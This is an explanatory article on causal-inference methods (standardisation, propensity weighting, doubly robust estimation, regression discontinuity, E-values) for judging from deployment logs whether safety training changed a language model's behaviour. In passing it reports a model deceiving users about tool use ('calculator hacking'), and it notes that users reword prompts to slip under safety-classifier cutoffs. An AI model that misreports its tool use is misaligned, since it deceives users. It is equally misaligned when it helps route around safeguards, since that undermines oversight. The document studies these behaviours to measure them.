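# Covariate balancing and observational logs: estimating whether a safety intervention changed a deployed language model's behaviour

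## The question, the logs and the potential-outcomes framework

Covariate balancing is a family of statistical methods for comparing two groups that were not randomly assigned. Medical researchers use it when doctors decided which patients got a drug, because the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with. The researchers weight, match or transform the records until the two groups have similar recorded characteristics (the covariates), then compare the patients' outcomes.

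Developers of large language models face the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to respond more carefully to people in distress, deploys it alongside a version without that training, and keeps logs from both. The developer wants to know whether this safety intervention changed the deployed model's behaviour. If the two models answered different prompts, comparing the rates of bad responses in their logs mixes the effect of the training with the difference between the prompts.

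Researchers usually separate these with the potential-outcomes framework, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to non-randomised data in the 1970s. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models. In its notation, X is the prompt and its context, A is the choice of system, and Y is the outcome. Here A = 1 means that the safety-trained model answered and A = 0 that the baseline did.

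### What a log row holds

Each row of the log describes one response. It holds the user's prompt, its context (earlier turns, the system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, and perhaps some facts about the account), the name of the model that answered, the response, and a grade. The grade Y is typically 1 for undesired behaviour and 0 for acceptable behaviour. It often comes from another language model, because there are millions of conversations, too many for staff to read.

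In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT from four deployments. They had a GPT-5 model grade the final response of each conversation for behaviours that ranged from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The behaviours are rare. For example, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to share their data, so any effect estimated from such logs would be the effect on the remaining traffic.

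The natural unit is a single turn. When OpenAI began moving emotional conversations to other models, Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. One model may therefore answer a user's fourth message and another the fifth. Comparing those two turns is not a valid before-and-after test, for a reason that Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates with a headache. If the headache persists before an aspirin and disappears afterwards, the aspirin may have worked, or the headache may have been about to pass. The same person at two moments therefore counts as two units, as does the same conversation at two turns.

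### Potential outcomes and average effects

Each prompt has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the grade that the log would show if the safety-trained model answered, and Y(0) the grade if the baseline did. The log reveals only one of them. The average effect is the mean difference over a stated population of prompts:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The conditional effect is the same mean among prompts that share the features x:

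τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Because Y = 1 denotes misbehaviour, a negative effect means the intervention reduced it. The intervention changed deployed behaviour if, over some population of prompts, the misbehaviour rate would be different with the safety-trained model answering every prompt than with the baseline answering every prompt. A fall in the rate after a release doesn't establish this, because users and their requests change too.

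### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a router, software that picks the model for each prompt. Such routers exist. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that divert certain biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5. The numbers below are invented.

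Of 100,000 prompts, 20% are sensitive. The router sends 90% of the sensitive prompts and 10% of the ordinary ones to the safety-trained model.

| Prompts | Model that answers | Number of prompts | Misbehaviour rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Safety-trained | 18,000 | 2% | 360 |
| Sensitive | Baseline | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Ordinary | Safety-trained | 8,000 | 0.05% | 4 |
| Ordinary | Baseline | 72,000 | 0.1% | 72 |

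The safety-trained model misbehaves less often than the baseline on both kinds of prompt. But its log contains 364 cases of misbehaviour in 26,000 responses (1.40%), while the baseline's log contains 172 in 74,000 (0.23%). Comparing the raw rates would wrongly suggest that the intervention raised misbehaviour by 1.17 percentage points.

The culprit is the mix. Sensitive prompts make up 69% of what the safety-trained model saw and under 3% of what the baseline saw. Standardisation repairs this by applying each model's rates to the same mix, that of all 100,000 prompts:

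safety-trained: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.44%

baseline: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%

The average effect is −0.64 points, a benefit. When a raw comparison has the opposite sign from the effects within groups, statisticians call the reversal the Yule–Simpson paradox. Ding's real example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where men had a 14-point higher admission rate overall, but the gaps within departments were smaller and mostly insignificant. The paradox affects only raw comparisons. An average effect is a weighted average of the conditional effects (here −3 points for sensitive prompts and −0.05 for ordinary ones), so if both conditional effects are negative, the average must be negative too.

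The average effect also depends on which prompts are included. The intervention reduced misbehaviour by 2.09 points over the 26,000 prompts that reached the safety-trained model, but would have reduced it by 0.13 points over the 74,000 that reached the baseline. Each average is correct for its own set of prompts. A developer deciding whether to extend the safety-trained model to the remaining traffic needs the 0.13-point estimate.

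### "Individual" effects are conditional effects

Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, points out that under the usual assumptions, the many machine-learning methods described as estimating "individual treatment effects" from this kind of data estimate τ(x), the average effect among all units with the same recorded features. In the paper's simulation, the effect on unit i is 1 + xᵢ + zᵢ, where the dataset records x but not z, and only x influences who gets treated. A regression can recover τ(x) almost perfectly. But when the correlation between x and z is −1/3, τ(x) is exactly 1 at every value of x, while about 36% of the individual effects are negative.

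The routing example could hide something similar. Suppose a tenth of the sensitive prompts have some odd phrasing, and the safety-trained model misbehaves on 11% of those and 1% of the others. Its average on sensitive prompts is still 2%. If the baseline misbehaves on 5% of both kinds, the conditional effect for sensitive prompts is still −3 points. Someone with a log that records only "sensitive" or "ordinary" could not tell that the intervention raised the misbehaviour rate by 6 points on the oddly phrased prompts.

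Richer features narrow this gap, and they can narrow it further for language models than for patients, because a model's distribution of responses depends only on its input, weights and sampling settings. If X contained the whole input, it would leave out no trait of the prompt. But long prompts hardly ever recur word for word, so any estimate has to use data from other prompts that some method treats as similar, and the result is again an average over a group.

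A deployed model usually draws its response at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. An intervention's effect on an individual prompt can therefore be defined in several ways. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, which uses schools and a new curriculum as its running example, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effect in one realisation, a unit's effect averaged over all the realisations that might have occurred, and the conditional effect for units with the same covariates. For a prompt with a binary grade, the effect in one realisation can only be −1, 0 or 1, while the prompt's average effect is the difference between its probabilities of misbehaviour with and without the intervention. In trials that Bynum and colleagues simulated from data on New York City high schools, a high percentage of schools had effects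 with different signs under different definitions.

The effect in one realisation has a deeper problem, because it depends on how the two models' random draws are related. Suppose every sensitive prompt has exactly the example's probabilities of misbehaviour, 5% for the baseline and 2% for the safety-trained model. If the models draw independently, the safety-trained model misbehaves where the baseline would not on 1.9% of prompts (0.02 × 0.95), and the reverse happens on 4.9%. If instead both models share one random number between 0 and 1, and the baseline misbehaves when it is below 0.05 and the safety-trained model when it is below 0.02, the intervention improves 3% of responses and never makes one worse. The net effect is −3 points in both cases, and the logs would look the same.

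Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that, in general, two causal models can agree on every experiment and still imply different answers to "what would this very response have been?" To get an answer, one has to assume a particular sampling mechanism. Their mechanism adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution (a standard choice for modelling maxima) to the model's score for each possible next token, then picks the token with the highest total. One can then infer which random numbers could have produced a logged response and reuse them with the altered model. They defend this choice of mechanism by precedent and simplicity, but other mechanisms would fit the same data.

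How much this matters depends on the outcome. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that when judges compare responses in pairs, giving the models the same source of randomness can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited samples. This can happen because a win depends on both responses at once. In a log with one grade per response, the average effect is the difference between two separate means, so it does not depend on how the random draws are linked. Average and conditional effects are therefore enough to answer the developer's question.

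### Three assumptions

Estimating the average effect from a log requires three assumptions. Zhang and Cai (2025) state them for text covariates in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*.

**Consistency** means that the grade recorded when the safety-trained model answered is the potential outcome Y(1). Bynum and colleagues note that, for sampled responses, this can be read as a match between distributions instead of single values. The assumption also requires that "the safety-trained model" refer to the same system throughout the log. Developers update system prompts during a deployment, and Williams and colleagues warn that such updates made their own comparison of misbehaviour rates over time harder to interpret. If the baseline and the safety-trained model differ in anything besides the safety intervention, such as one having newer weights or a longer system prompt,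 the logs can at best be used to estimate the combined effect of all the differences.

Most authors also assume that one unit's assignment does not affect another unit's outcome. Conversations can violate this assumption, because the response at turn four becomes part of the input at turn five. Treating everything before the current message as context helps, but the effect is then that of changing the model for one response, not of using the safety-trained model from the start of the conversation.

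**Unconfoundedness** means that, among prompts with the same X, the choice of model is unrelated to how either model would have behaved:

{Y(1), Y(0)} ⫫ A | X

A confounder is anything that influences both which model answers and how the answer is graded. In the example, sensitivity is the only confounder, and the log records it. The assumption would fail if the router also used an unlogged guess about the user's age and younger users drew worse responses. In Vegetabile's simulation, the mean squared error of the estimated conditional effects rose from about 0.02 to 5.7 once the unrecorded variable z also influenced assignment, even though the regression had the right form. Ding calls the assumption fundamentally untestable because it concerns unobserved outcomes. However, a developer can read the router's code to see which variables it uses.

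**Overlap** means that every kind of prompt had some chance of reaching each model, or 0 < e(X) < 1. The propensity score e(X) is the probability that a prompt with features X goes to the safety-trained model. In the example, e(X) is 0.9 for sensitive prompts and 0.1 for ordinary ones. If the router had sent every sensitive prompt to the safety-trained model, the log would contain no baseline responses to those prompts, so the baseline's 5% could not be estimated from it.

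If all three hold, the average effect equals a quantity that involves only logged variables:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[ E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X) ]

Frauen and colleagues call this step identification, and keep it apart from estimation, the work of computing the right-hand side from finite data. More rows help only with estimation. The grader is a good illustration. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.5% of the safety-trained model's acceptable responses, perhaps because it takes a careful discussion of self-harm for encouragement, and makes no errors on the baseline. The measured benefit shrinks from 0.64 points to about 0.14, and a log ten times as long would give the same 0.14 with a tighter confidence interval. (An equal rate of false flags on both models would nearly cancel.)

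### Three estimators

Outcome regression predicts the grade from the prompt, separately for each model. Write Q₁(X) and Q₀(X) for the predicted misbehaviour rates under the safety-trained model and the baseline. The estimate averages the difference over all n prompts, whichever model answered them:

(1/n) Σ [ Q₁(Xᵢ) − Q₀(Xᵢ) ]

With two kinds of prompt, the predictions are the four rates in the table, and the formula reproduces the standardised figures. With real prompts, the analyst has to choose a model for Q, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice. Ding's example of a restrictive model is a linear regression with additive terms for the treatment and the covariates, which forces the effect to be the same for every prompt. On the routing data, it would give an estimate of −0.64 points for both sensitive and ordinary prompts. This matches the true average only because the router's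 split between treatment and control happens to be equally uneven in the two groups.

Inverse propensity weighting leaves the outcome alone and models the assignment. Each response counts in inverse proportion to the chance that its prompt had of reaching the model that answered:

(1/n) Σ [ AᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

In the example, the safety-trained model's 360 sensitive cases each get a weight of 1/0.9, for a total of 400, and its 4 ordinary cases each get a weight of 10, for a total of 40. Its weighted rate is therefore 440 in 100,000, or 0.44%. The baseline's 100 sensitive cases each get a weight of 10 (1,000 in total) and its 72 ordinary cases each get a weight of 1/0.9 (80 in total), so its weighted rate is 1,080 in 100,000, or 1.08%. The difference is again −0.64 percentage points.

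The weights also show that the estimate depends heavily on the 2,000 sensitive prompts that the baseline answered. If each response is an independent draw, these prompts account for roughly nine tenths of the estimate's variance, and its standard error is about 0.10 points.

Weighting is attractive because it needs only one number per prompt, the propensity score e(X), which lies between 0 and 1 however long the prompt is. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if unconfoundedness holds given X, it also holds given e(X) alone, and that among prompts with the same score, the features have the same distribution in both groups.

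The formula above is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Its weights should add up to n in each group, but they generally don't when the scores are estimated. Suppose the weights for the safety-trained model add up to 98,000 instead of 100,000. If Y marks misbehaviour, the estimated rate is 0.43% instead of 0.44%, which hardly matters, but if Y marks acceptable responses, the rate falls by two percentage points, three times the effect under study. The Hájek estimator avoids this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights in each group. In Ding's analysis of school meals and children's body mass index, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate was −1.52 and the Hájek estimate was −0.16, much closer to the estimates from the other adjustment methods.

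The doubly robust estimator uses both models. It starts from the regression predictions and adds a weighted average of their errors:

(1/n) Σ [ Q₁(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − Q₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − Q₀(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)(Yᵢ − Q₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ]

It gets its name because it converges on the true effect if either Q or e is right. The example shows this when each part is made wrong in turn. Suppose the regression ignores the prompt and predicts 1.40% for every response of the safety-trained model and 0.23% for every response of the baseline. With the correct propensity scores, the error terms subtract 0.96 points from the 1.40% and add 0.85 to the 0.23%, so the estimate is −0.64 points. If instead the regression is correct but e is set to 0.26 for every prompt, the overall share that went to the safety-trained model, the estimate is again −0.64. The regression's errors average zero in every cell of the table,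 so the wrong weights have no effect. With both parts wrong, the estimate is +1.17 points, the same as the raw comparison. An analyst whose log didn't record which prompts were sensitive would get this result with any of the three estimators.

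## How prompts reach one model or the other, and what each route allows

A developer usually knows how its system assigned prompts to models, and can use this knowledge to largely determine whether unconfoundedness and overlap hold. The assignment may depend on a router, a classifier score passing a threshold, the user's choice, a rollout schedule, or a deliberate random draw. Large deployments can use several of these routes at once. Different routes justify different estimates, so the log should record the route for every response.

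### Routers that read only logged features

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent (for example, "think hard about this"). If the log contains everything such a router uses, no unlogged trait of the user or prompt can influence its choice, and unconfoundedness holds by construction.

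OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users switching models, so the same prompt may go to different models in different months. The log therefore has to record the router's version. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model takes over. Heavy users may write different prompts from other people, so the covariates X should also include whether the user had reached the limit.

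A complete log creates the opposite problem, a lack of overlap, when the router has no random element. Such a router always sends the same input to the same model, so if X holds all of its inputs, e(X) is exactly 0 or 1 for every prompt. This doesn't show in the worked example because X there is only a label, "sensitive" or "ordinary". The router sent 10% of the sensitive prompts to the baseline. If it picked them at random, the baseline's 5% misbehaviour rate on them is a fair estimate for the other sensitive prompts. But if it picked them by a finer score, they are probably the mildest ones, and the baseline would have done worse on the rest. An analyst who coarsens X to regain overlap has to assume that the details the router used within each category don't affect the grade.

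Sometimes even a coarse X leaves no overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that, at launch, when classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions, but DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

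### Score thresholds

Many classifiers produce a score, and the system switches models when the score passes a cutoff. Here the lack of overlap is an opportunity, because prompts just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike. Regression discontinuity compares them. If S is the score and c the cutoff, the estimate is the jump in the misbehaviour rate at c:

effect at the cutoff = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

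The analyst fits one regression to the data on each side of the cutoff c and compares their predictions at c. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) points out that analysts can check from the data whether the probability of treatment changes abruptly at the cutoff. The method also requires the average potential outcomes to be continuous in the score there, so that nothing else jumps at the same point.

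The 2023 companion volume, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explains that the design estimates the average effect only at the cutoff. In the routing example, this is the effect on borderline prompts, which could differ from both the −3 points for clearly sensitive prompts and the −0.05 for ordinary ones. The estimate would also be imprecise. If 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts score close enough to the cutoff to be useful, half of them on each side, and about 1% of the responses are bad, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, as large as the average effect across all prompts.

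The design fails when people can influence which side of the cutoff they fall on. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of Chilean school classes, whose sizes show irregularities that invalidate such comparisons. Chatbot users can influence their side by rewording prompts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page about Fable 5 and 5.1, tells users who switch back after a fallback that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. The prompts just below the cutoff will then include reworded versions of prompts that were originally above it, from people determined to get an answer. The standard check is to look for a jump in the number of prompts at the cutoff. Using only each user's first attempt avoids the problem.

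Repeated scoring causes a subtler failure. Anthropic's classifiers check every request, and after a fallback the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. An analyst who wants one score per conversation might take the highest, since it shows whether the conversation ever crossed the threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) studies this choice for hospital alerts, where software scores a patient's risk repeatedly and an early alert changes the care that determines later scores.

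Hait's example uses scores between −1 and 1, with the cutoff at 0. An alert lowers every patient's risk by 4 percentage points. It also shifts the second score by one unit, down for half the patients and up for the other half. Just below the cutoff, where nobody has had an alert, the average risk is 35%. Just above it, the average risk would be 40% without the alert's benefit, because this group includes patients whose second score would have been high if the alert hadn't lowered it. The alert lowers that 40% to 36%, so comparing the two groups gives a 1-point increase in risk.

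The usual check misses this because the upward and downward shifts cancel, leaving the same density of patients on both sides of the cutoff. Narrower windows around the cutoff and machine-learning adjustment don't remove the bias. If all the shifts go in one direction, any bias comes with a jump in the density, and for a yes/no outcome the size of that jump relative to the density just above the cutoff limits the bias. Hait proposes using the first score instead and dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in the probability of treatment. This works when early and late alerts have the same effect. With a chatbot, feedback on later scores is hard to avoid because the new model's reply becomes part of the text that the classifier scores next.

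### Users who choose their model

When users pick the model, the log may not record their reasons. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) represents those reasons as a hidden user state that influences both the choice and the score. A reader who likes concise summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate it more generously. In coding, the difficulty of a repository may affect both which assistant the programmer picks and whether its patch works. In such cases the log, however large, can't establish how well each model would do on the same work.

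Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for "backdoor adjustment", the removal of confounding by conditioning on recorded variables. For safety grades, the answer depends largely on what information the grader receives. A user's rating can depend directly on taste or mood, but an automated grader that receives only the conversation is affected by the user's state only if it shows in the text. The same is true of the model. So if X is the model's entire input, the potential grades depend only on X and random sampling, and the user's reasons for choosing a model don't confound the comparison after conditioning on X. Jin and Syrgkanis make the corresponding assumption about the model's output, but only for single-round generation.

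Anthropic says that its models read memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the prompt. Even an analyst who has all of this input must reduce it to features, which may discard the detail that linked the user's choice of model to the grade.

A second obstacle is that some users cannot choose between the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two models that share the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, and they do so for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. This makes it harder to measure the effect of the safeguards by comparing the two models' logs, even though the shared underlying model makes them look ideal for the purpose. If Mythos's log contained far more exploit code than Fable's, the main reason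 might be that security teams had asked for it.

### Rollouts by date, region or plan

Developers often release a model or a safeguard in stages. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic made it fully available to API customers but planned to include it in subscription plans for only about two weeks, after which subscribers would need usage credits. A comparison of Fable 5 with an older model would therefore involve a different mix of customers during those two weeks than afterwards.

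The rule that assigns prompts to models can also change. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Many biology questions that an Opus model would have answered in July then went to Fable 5, so Fable's rate of biology-related misbehaviour could have risen or fallen even if the model had not changed.

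If the date alone decides which model answers, adding it to X destroys overlap. Leaving it out requires the assumption that the date affects the grade only through the prompts. That assumption is defensible with a text-only grader if the system prompt, the tools and the grader stayed the same. The same issue arises when region or plan decides which model answers. For example, a French prompt and an American one may both be "sensitive" and still differ in ways that affect the grade.

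A staggered rollout offers another way to account for changes over time. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms to follow. An analyst can subtract the change on the later platforms from the change on the earlier ones over the same weeks. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the update.

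For rare behaviours, the estimated effect of a safeguard can change sign depending on whether "the same trend" means the same change in percentage points or the same proportional change. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 1.0% to 0.7% on the platform that gets a safeguard early, and from 0.2% to 0.1% on the one still waiting. If the early platform's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same 0.1 points, it would have reached 0.9%, so the safeguard lowered it by 0.2 points. If it would have halved, as the other platform's rate did, it would have reached 0.5%, so the safeguard raised it by 0.2 points. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right, although a long record from before the rollout helps.

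### Random assignment with known probabilities

If the router assigns each prompt at random and logs the probability it used, the propensity score is known. Inverse propensity weighting then gives an unbiased estimate, provided each prompt had some chance of reaching each model. This holds even when users have hidden traits, because the random draw can't depend on those traits once the probability is fixed.

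Companies often don't record the probabilities with which their algorithms make each choice. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) write in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation for recommendation systems with a large catalogue. A router that chooses between two models would need to log only one extra number per row, the probability of sending the prompt to one of them.

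Analysts who lack this probability have to estimate it. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a health-coaching system by training classifiers to predict the system's past decisions about tools and style from features of the turn and the user. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. Errors of that size can greatly distort the estimated benefit. In the routing example, if the analyst put a sensitive prompt's chance of reaching the baseline at 0.2 instead of 0.1, each of those 2,000 responses would get half its proper weight. The estimated benefit would shrink from 0.64 points to 0.17, even with the Hájek correction.

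Athey, Imbens and Ji find randomness in how language models sample their responses, since each response is one of several that the user might have received. They call each such draw a "micro experiment", meaning an experiment with one participant. Their running example is a lending platform where a language model writes two pitches tailored to each respondent and the platform randomly picks which one to send. The log records the outcome and the features of both pitches, including the one that wasn't sent.

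The unseen pitch solves the selection problem. The model may generate two pitches that appeal to guilt for a respondent predicted to be susceptible to it, and two that don't for someone else. Comparing these people would mix the effect of the appeal with differences in their characters. But if only one of a respondent's two pitches appeals to guilt, chance alone decides which one they read. Averaging over many such cases identifies an effect of the appeal, even though hidden traits influenced which pair the model generated and no two people had the same pair.

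The analyst can get such data from a chatbot by calling the model a second time with the same input and logging how probable each response was. This doubles the cost of the sampled queries. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the analyst can sample several more responses to estimate how often the feature appears.

The method suits questions about how a response affects its reader, such as whether mentioning a crisis line changes what a distressed user does next. The estimate combines the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it in that model's writing. The method can't answer the developer's question, because both candidates come from the baseline and contain no information about a model with different training. Answering that question requires choosing at random between the two models.

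### When more than the model changes

Even perfect randomisation doesn't separate the effect of the safety training from that of any system prompt, output filter or tools that come with it. The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is an extreme case of such a package, since the two models differ in capability as well as in safeguards. If the package changes during the logging period, the estimated effect is an average over the versions, weighted by how often each one ran. Athey and colleagues note that even this interpretation requires the choice of version to be unconfounded.

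Filters that act on the response cause a worse problem. Anthropic blocks some requests before the model has produced anything and others after it has begun to answer. In the second case, which model finishes the answer depends on what the first model was writing, and so on that model's potential outcome. If a filter catches half of the baseline's bad responses to sensitive prompts and passes those prompts to the safety-trained model, the misbehaviour rate among the baseline's completed responses falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and its apparent disadvantage shrinks from 3 points to 0.6. Logging the full prompt doesn't correct this bias. The analyst has to keep the interrupted drafts and count them under the model that wrote them.

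Missing grades can bias the estimate in a similar way. Frauen and colleagues warn that often only a subset of outputs gets a label. In the health-coaching log, users rated 80% of turns, and the researchers' doubly robust estimator also weights each rated turn by the inverse of its estimated chance of being rated. Safety logs need the same weighting if, for example, the grader examines every response that a user complained about but only a sample of the others.

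### Conversations and retries

In a conversation, the user's later messages depend partly on which model answered the earlier ones. Suppose a coin flip assigns each of 2,000 distressed users to one of the two models for a two-turn conversation. 40% of users write an acute second message after the baseline's first reply, compared with 20% after the safety-trained model's. On acute messages, the baseline misbehaves 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 4%. On other messages, the rates are 1% and 0.5%.

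The misbehaviour rate at the second turn is therefore 4.6% for the baseline and 1.2% for the safety-trained model, a benefit of 3.4 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for the second message as if it were an ordinary covariate gets only 2.15 points, because the adjustment removes the part of the benefit that came from calming the user down. To estimate the effect of using one model throughout a conversation, an analyst who adjusts for later messages needs methods designed for treatments that vary over time. *A First Course in Causal Inference* covers these methods in a separate chapter.

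Those methods need unconfoundedness and overlap at every turn, and overlap shrinks quickly as conversations get longer. If each message in a sensitive conversation has an independent 90% chance of going to the safety-trained model, about 35% of ten-turn conversations stay with that model throughout, and only one in ten billion stays with the baseline. Message-by-message routing, which OpenAI described for emotional conversations, therefore produces plenty of data for comparing single responses but almost none for comparing whole conversations. The health-coaching researchers likewise evaluate single turns and don't claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

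Single-turn estimates are also limited, because the model's answer depends on who wrote the earlier replies. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for conversations in which models call external software functions, shows each model the correct earlier turns and then scores its next one. The paper lists as a limitation that models can pick up the style of those turns, which inflates later scores. In a mixed log, a safety-trained model that takes over at turn six may imitate the baseline model's five earlier replies, and might behave better in a conversation it had started itself.

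Users can also respond to a refusal by trying the other model. Suppose 1,000 people each send a harmful request to the safety-trained model, which refuses 980. Of those refused, 300 resend the request to the baseline, which complies with 60. The safety-trained model's own misbehaviour rate is 2%, but 8% of the people eventually got a harmful answer. The baseline's log has also gained 300 requests from unusually persistent users. Resending breaks the assumption that one unit's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome. Counting outcomes per user or per original request captures the 8%, but that figure applies only while both models are available. If the developer withdrew the baseline, those 300 people would have to go elsewhere.

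### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Most of these routes will leave some doubt about hidden confounders. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, without settling whether one exists. Frauen and colleagues consider it largely an open question how to adapt such methods to evaluating language models, but the standard versions already work on a log with two models and a yes/no grade.

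The **marginal sensitivity model**, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far a hidden factor U can shift assignment. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) defines it through the odds of treatment. Knowing U as well as X may change those odds by at most a factor Λ:

1/Λ ≤ [e(X,U) / (1 − e(X,U))] ÷ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] ≤ Λ

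Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the routing example, a sensitive prompt has odds of 9 to 1 of reaching the safety-trained model. With Λ = 2, a hidden factor could put the odds anywhere from 4.5 to 1 to 18 to 1, or probabilities between 82% and 95%.

The analyst then calculates the largest and smallest effects compatible with the log. For behaviour this rare, a model's misbehaviour rate on the prompts of each kind that it *didn't* receive can lie anywhere between 1/Λ and Λ times its rate on those it did. With Λ = 2, the baseline's rate on the 18,000 sensitive prompts that went to the other model could be from 2.5% to 10%. Combining the extremes for both models gives an average effect between −1.59 and −0.11 percentage points. The range reaches zero when Λ is about 2.4.

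*An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) criticises this model as too pessimistic because a single value of X can determine Λ. If a hidden factor strongly affected the routing of one rare kind of prompt, Λ would have to be large, and the bounds would allow equally strong confounding for every prompt. The paper proposes limiting the average discrepancy instead.

The **E-value**, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures strength by two risk ratios. One is how many times as common the hidden factor is in one group as in the other (call it a). The other is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome (b). Ding's textbook proves that such a factor can distort the observed risk ratio by at most

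ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a = b and solving for the value that would fully explain an observed risk ratio RR gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking and lung cancer, with a risk ratio of 10.73, the E-value is about 21. For a protective effect, one first inverts the ratio. In the routing example, the adjusted risk ratio is 0.44/1.08, or 0.41. Its inverse is 2.45, and the E-value is about 4.3. (Using the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, it is about 3.4.)

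A hidden factor could explain away the whole benefit if it were 4.3 times as common among the baseline's prompts as among comparable prompts sent to the safety-trained model, and also multiplied the misbehaviour rate by 4.3. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, a factor only 3 times as common would have to multiply the misbehaviour rate by 9. The factor would also have to make the baseline look worse than it is, as a popular jailbreak would if people mostly sent it to the baseline.

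Critics object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio and adds no information. Ding concedes that this is partly true. The E-value does need a benchmark, and one option is to treat a logged covariate as if it were missing and measure how strong a hidden factor it would have been. In the example, the sensitive flag is about 26 times as common among the safety-trained model's prompts as among the baseline's, and it multiplies misbehaviour by 40 for one model and 50 for the other. By the formula, a factor this strong could distort the risk ratio by up to 17 times. Omitting the flag changes the ratio about 15-fold, from 0.41 to 6.0. An unlogged factor of similar strength, working in the other direction, could easily reverse the result.

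An E-value of 4.3 gives little protection by this measure, but the comparison is harsh. The router's purpose was to separate sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, so whatever it left out may well be weaker. Ding also knows of no formal justification for the leave-one-out approach. How the prompts reached the models is better evidence. There is no unlogged confounder to worry about if a router read only logged features, but if users chose the model, it is quite conceivable that an unlogged factor was four times as common in one group.

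Many logs contain both kinds of traffic. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) allows arbitrary confounding in a fraction ε of the units and none in the rest, and *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives sharp bounds for a similar mixture. With ε = 1, the bounds for a yes/no outcome span 100 percentage points and always include zero. For rare behaviours, even a tiny ε can make the bounds include zero. Each confounded prompt could in principle hide an effect of nearly 100 points, so confounding in fewer than 1% of prompts would be enough to leave the sign of the 0.64-point benefit undetermined. It is much better to log which prompts reached a model through user choice and analyse them separately.

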